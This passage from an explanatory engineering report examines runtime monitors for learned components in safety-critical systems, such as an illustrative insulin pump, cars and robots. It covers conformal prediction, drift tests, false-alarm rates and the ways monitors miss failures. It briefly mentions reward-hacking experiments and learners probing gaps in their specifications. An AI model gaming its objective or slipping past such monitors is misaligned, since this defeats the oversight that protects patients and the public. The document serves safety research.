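Supporters of runtime assurance can reply that the manufacturer doesn't have to foresee such tricks, because the pump has only two main hazards. If the monitor blocks any dose that would be dangerous without a snack, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at it. On this view, engineers should stop trying to specify the learned component and instead set a few limits on the whole system, which they can state exactly and verify once.

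Critics reply that this moves the problem to specifying the limits. Laidlaw and colleagues say that constraints in reinforcement learning simply shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights. Inadequate specification was also the most common primary cause in the 34 control-system incidents that HSE analysed, and those systems did not learn. A learning system could make gaps in a specification more dangerous, because it may keep trying new behaviour until it finds one.

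HSE's figures partly support both sides. Some of the inadequate specifications may have lacked a simple limit that a better hazard analysis would have supplied, but the percentages don't show how many. The reward-hacking experiments also overstate the danger to a system with independent limits, because the researchers deliberately gave the learners flawed objectives and nothing blocked the learners' actions.

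The argument for relying on a few limits is most convincing when the harm depends on a quantity that the system can measure and control directly, such as a motor's speed. It is weaker for the insulin pump, whose limits depend on estimates of glucose and active insulin. It is weakest for a car that has to give way to pedestrians, because that requirement must mention pedestrians, and only a learned component can recognise them.

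The manufacturer could find out which side is right about its own product by recording, for each dangerous episode in service, whether the pump had broken a stated limit. If the pump had broken a limit in 18 of the first 20 episodes, better enforcement of the existing limits would probably prevent most of the harm. If it had stayed within every limit in 18 of them, the manufacturer would need new requirements, and a stricter monitor for the old ones would make little difference.

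## Do runtime monitors detect failures in time?

A monitor can check "no insulin below 70" with a simple comparison, but to check "give way to pedestrians" it has to rely on a learned component. Engineers use other monitors to estimate whether such a component's output is safe to rely on, usually without a right answer to compare it with. These estimates may be wrong or arrive too late to help.

A monitor can sometimes use a stated rule to check a learned component indirectly. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that checked whether a perception network's detections were confident and consistent. In 100 difficult simulated runs, the network broke its safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, although by the rule of three the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. The paper attributes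 a missed failure to a gap in the specification, the usual weakness of rule monitors.

### How a monitor judges a single output

Some monitors measure how far an input is from the training data. If glucose in the pump's training records averaged 140 with a standard deviation of 40, a reading of 300 is four standard deviations away, and the monitor could reject the dose. (The pump's figures remain illustrative.) Two ordinary values can also make an unusual pair, such as high glucose and a steep fall. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

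√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)),

where *x* is the list of inputs, *μ* is the list of their averages in training, and Σ records how they vary together. Another method, the box monitor, stores the range of values that signals inside the network took during training and rejects anything outside it.

Other monitors use the model's confidence in its answer. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the monitor rejects the most likely answer if its probability is below, say, 80%. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), this score is still a strong baseline for catching wrong answers, and careful evaluations found that more elaborate alternatives rarely beat it.

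A network can be confident about things it has never seen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. When it was shown dogs, its confidence overlapped entirely with its confidence about trucks. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, includes a classifier that recognises surgical instruments. When the classifier reported a grasper, its confidence averaged 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from another dataset. On that dataset, monitors based on the classifier's output ranked an unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a familiar one only 34% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

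A monitor can also compare the outputs of several separately trained models. If five dosing models output between 0.4 and 0.6 units, the dose is probably reasonable, but if their outputs range from 0 to 1.4, at least some must be wrong. However, models trained on the same mislabelled meals may all output the same bad dose. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement to detect when a model has deteriorated on a whole set of new data. Its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rates varied more from run to run than those of other methods.

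### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range that should contain the right answer. Say the pump predicts glucose half an hour ahead, and the manufacturer has 99 past predictions that it didn't use for training. To cover at least 90% of new cases, the manufacturer sorts the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that error is 24 mg/dL, a prediction of 100 becomes a range of 76 to 124. The monitor can then raise an alarm whenever the range extends below 70.

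The guarantee holds for any model, because a worse model gets a wider range. But it requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Consecutive glucose readings aren't exchangeable, because each resembles the one before. Drift also breaks the assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all readings. If a third of readings come at night, the range could be right 95% of the time by day and only 80% at night.

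Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use an adaptive version that doesn't assume exchangeability. It widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. If *δ* is the target miss rate, the rate used at step *t* changes by

*δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *γ*(*δ* − *e*ₜ),

where *e*ₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. Lin and colleagues used *δ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.005, so one miss lowers the rate from 0.1 to 0.0955.

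Over *T* steps, the actual miss rate is then within about 181/*T* of 10%, whatever happens to the data. The pump makes 288 predictions a day, so after one day the guarantee still allows a miss rate above 70%. It takes about nine weeks to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target. Since the guarantee covers only the long-run average, all the misses could also come on the few nights when glucose falls steeply.

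### Drift tests on streams of data

A drift test looks for a change across many cases instead of judging each output. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a method called "testing by betting". To apply the idea to the pump, take the claim that glucose falls too low on at most 5% of nights. Start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 4 after each night of low glucose, and multiply it by 0.842 after each other night. If the true rate is 5%, the stake has no tendency to grow, because

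0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1.

The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, so the pump can raise an alarm at 100 with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over its whole life.

If the rate rises to 20%, the stake reaches 100 in about 33 nights. If it rises only to 10%, the stake tends to shrink, and the alarm may never go off. Smaller multipliers would detect this rise, but even the best would take about 220 nights for a single wearer.

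Such tests can work much faster when the data arrive quickly. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) applies a related method to a simulated aircraft that steers itself along a runway. In the trials, the monitor distinguished a degraded sensor from a new environment, detected both sooner than an earlier method, and raised no false alerts.

The bet on low-glucose nights uses outcomes, which many systems don't have in time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that correct answers are often unavailable in service, so engineers watch for changes in the inputs or predictions instead. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a test on inputs alone can't detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs look the same. For example, when a wearer starts taking steroids,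 such a test may detect nothing until wrong doses have changed the readings.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation of a mental-health classifier in which the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. No monitor that lacked the correct answers gave a reliable signal. A monitor that received the answers immediately raised an alarm soon after the decline began, but with realistic delays of months to years, it never raised one before the simulation ended.

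### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many published monitors try to identify unfamiliar inputs, a task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. But an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong output. When a wearer eats at midnight for the first time, the pump receives an unfamiliar record, but the dose may still be right. An ordinary-looking record can also lead to a wrong dose, as when a sensor reads 62 because the wearer is lying on it.

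In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how much this difference matters. They paired familiar images with 27 sets of unfamiliar ones, including new kinds of object, blurred or brightened pictures, and pictures altered to fool a network. They tested each pairing on two network designs, for 54 tests in total. A perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, would have missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images.

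Even a monitor that perfectly detected unfamiliar images would have rejected many correct answers. At one level of added brightness, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images as unfamiliar would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors on both tasks. The rankings differed, so a manufacturer that chose the best OOD detector might not get the best error detector. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites later studies that also found OOD methods generally weaker at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) therefore defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, regardless of how familiar the input is.

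The 7% probably understates the problem in ordinary use, where unfamiliar inputs are rare. For example, if a network is wrong about 5% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones, a perfect OOD detector misses one error in 21 in a test with equal numbers of each. If only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it misses about 50 errors in 51.

### How well monitors have done in experiments

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) at the University of York trained a monitor to recognise conditions in which a network becomes unreliable. They started with a network that read speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy, then added haze and blur to 4,110 photographs, at five levels each and in every combination, to make 102,750 images. The network was at least 70% accurate in 15 of the 25 combinations, which they labelled safe for normal driving.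 They labelled seven others as requiring a lower speed and three as requiring the car to stop driving itself. The monitor, a second network, learned to assign images to these three levels with 92% accuracy.

A monitor that always output "normal" would have been right 60% of the time. The 92% may also be too high, because the researchers shuffled the altered images before splitting them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both. The monitor also rates only the conditions and doesn't check whether the network read a sign correctly, so the network could still misread up to 30% of signs at the "normal" level.

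A test of a monitor for photographs of car welds has a similar limitation, because it counted an alarm as correct if the image was degraded, whether or not the weld classifier had made a mistake. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) reports that an independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor detected 90 to 100% of images with serious blur or bad lighting, depending on the defect, and 68 to 79% of its alarms were correct by that measure.

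In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured the mistakes of a network that located runways in synthetic images from landing aircraft. It was wrong on about 20% of the 2,212 images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating domain. The second compared the image's brightness, colour and detail with those of the training images, and the third was a box monitor on the network's internal signals. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

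| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 41% |

Catching 48% of errors is only slightly better than chance here, because a monitor that rejected 41% of images at random would catch about 41% of errors. Only the monitor on internal signals did clearly better than random rejection. This comparison may be unfair to the operating-domain monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the domain even when the network is right about them. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and they conclude that these reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

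They also tested corrupted images. With medium blur, the image-properties monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. The internal-signals monitor caught 22% of those errors. It had been the most selective on ordinary images, so a monitor's performance in normal conditions may poorly predict its performance when the camera is failing.

Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts danger directly rather than judging whether a situation is familiar. It forecasts a vehicle's path for the next five time steps, calculates the STL robustness score of a safe-distance rule, and uses adaptive conformal prediction to allow for forecast errors. It also retrains on cases it predicted badly. They tested it on a simulated model car in a corridor and a simulated race car in traffic, under conditions that neither car's controller had trained on. In each table cell, the first figure is for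 forecasting alone and the second is for the full method.

| Condition | Violations predicted | Alarms that were right | Average warning, out of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser measurements missing | 48% → 94% | 100% → 76% | 2.9 → 4.8 |
| Noisy laser measurements | 79% → 98% | 97% → 79% | 4.0 → 4.9 |
| Five other cars on the track | 82% → 98% | 71% → 59% | 4.2 → 4.9 |

These results are among the best for early warning, but they depend on the monitor receiving the exact positions of the vehicle and every obstacle. A real car would have to get those positions from the same kind of perception software that makes monitoring necessary.

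Comparisons on real robots are less encouraging. *ReAP* (2026) tested seven monitors on robots that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would score 50%, and the monitors scored between 51% and 90%. One monitor scored 89% on plates but only 63% on cubes. In 600 simulated robot runs, *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) found that monitors using the network's internal signals performed best overall.

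### One true alarm in 106

In the robot tests, between a quarter and half of all runs failed. Failures in a safety-critical system should be far rarer, so a monitor's alarms would be much less trustworthy there.

Consider a monitor for the pump that detects 95% of unsafe steps and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. If one step in 10,000 is unsafe, a million steps produce:

| | Steps | Alarms |
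|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 95 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, about one in 106. At 288 steps a day, the wearer would get about three false alarms a day and a true one about every five weeks. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to less than 0.01%.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the alarm does. Many are acceptable if each one only makes the pump cancel one extra dose, but three a day are probably too many if they wake the wearer. Vardal and colleagues warn that people may ignore a monitor with too many false alarms or turn it off.

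One proposal is to wait for several high-risk inputs in a row before giving a warning. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce their rate from one in 100 to one in a million. But a wearer who lies on the sensor for an hour causes a series of related false readings, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the third alarm also delays the pump's warning by ten minutes.

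### The time budget

A correct alarm is useful only if

detection time + switching time + recovery time < time to harm.

Suppose the wearer's blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and becomes dangerous at 54 mg/dL. As in the 11 p.m. example, sensor lag and the five-minute cycle can delay the pump's response by 20 minutes. Only after that delay can the pump stop delivering insulin or wake the wearer to eat some sugar.

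| | Stop insulin | Wake the wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Switching or waking | 0 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Recovery | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Lowest starting glucose that leaves enough time | 174 | 134 |

If the fall starts at 120, glucose reaches 54 in 33 minutes, so neither response works in time. The monitor has to predict the fall while glucose is still at an ordinary level, where most of its alarms will be false. Waiting for three alarms in a row would raise both starting values by 20.

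In faster systems, the monitor's computing time also matters. The robot policy in *ReAP* took 67 milliseconds to run, while the monitors took 10 to 776 milliseconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second would cover about 23 metres before the slowest monitor finished.

The forecast also has to extend far enough ahead. Lin and colleagues' monitor forecast only five steps ahead and warned almost five steps before a violation, which was nearly the maximum. That is enough for a fallback controller that needs three steps to recover, but not for one that needs six. *Progress Probes $P^2$* measures detection time as the share of a run that has passed when the monitor first reports a failure. This helps compare monitors, but engineers would still need to know how much time remained and how long recovery would take.

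### When the monitored model keeps changing

Guérin and colleagues define a perfect monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs that a particular network gets wrong. If the network's weights change, it will probably get different inputs wrong, so the old monitor will no longer be perfect.

In the pump, a box monitor might have recorded that an internal signal stayed between 0.2 and 0.8 during training. After a month of nightly updates, ordinary evenings might produce 1.1 and cause false alarms, while a dangerous evening that used to produce 1.1 might now produce 0.6 and pass. A monitor that checks only the pump's inputs avoids this problem, but it would keep rejecting night-shift records long after the model had learned to handle them.

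The best type of monitor may change too. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that different OOD detectors do well depending on how the trained network represents its inputs. It also gives a way to shortlist detectors for a new model from measurements of the network, without any unfamiliar data. This could help after retraining, although a shortlisted detector isn't necessarily good enough for safety.

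Vardal and colleagues would rebuild the monitors whenever developers retrain the model. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) proposes recalibrating monitors at set intervals if the system learns. In its framework, developers define the requirements, identify the inputs and outputs that could threaten them, build and test monitors for those, and keep records in service to find failures the monitors missed. The paper reports no new experiments, so it provides no evidence about how often recalibration is necessary. Recalibrating every pump each night would create 10,000 new monitors to test each day. Recalibrating monthly would leave some monitors up to 30 updates out of date.

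The monitor could instead learn by itself, like the one Lin and colleagues built. When its forecasts are poor, it trains a new forecaster and keeps the old ones, which reduces forgetting. In traffic, this retraining raised the share of alarms that were correct from 54% to 59%. When laser measurements were missing, it lowered that share from 92% to 76% but raised the share of violations predicted from 56% to 94%.

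The long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal prediction doesn't depend on how good the forecaster is, so engineers can verify the fixed procedure around the forecaster once instead of verifying every forecaster. But the procedure checks each forecast against what the system later measures. If the wearer sleeps on the sensor, forecasts of low readings will match the low readings that follow, and the monitor will count them as successes. Kaakai and Raffi recommend that a monitor share no dangerous cause of failure with the model it watches, and a pump with one glucose sensor can't fully meet that condition. Lin and colleagues tested only controllers that had finished learning. They say the method could apply to controllers that learn in service, but leave that test to future work.

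Slow degradation is hard to detect even with a good sensor. Suppose the share of nights with low glucose, across all the pumps, rises from 5% by half a percentage point a week. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the rate rises three points from one week to the next would never raise one, although the rate would reach 15% after 20 weeks. The manufacturer could instead take each week's rise above the original 5%, subtract one point as an allowance, and keep a running total. With a limit of 15 points on the total, the alarm would come in week 10, when the rate was 10%.

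This cumulative sum is a standard tool of statistical process control, a set of methods that factories use to detect when a process is going wrong. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) uses these methods to look for drift when the right answers are not available. In simulations with limited computing power, the paper's approach detected more drift than earlier methods.

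*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates how much a model's accuracy has fallen as conditions gradually change, and requests a few correct answers when that estimate becomes too uncertain. Its estimates were better than those of existing methods in several experiments with gradual change. For the pump, the correct answers could come from finger-prick blood tests, which would also reveal a bad sensor. The pump would have to request these tests sparingly, because a wearer asked for one every night would probably soon stop doing them.
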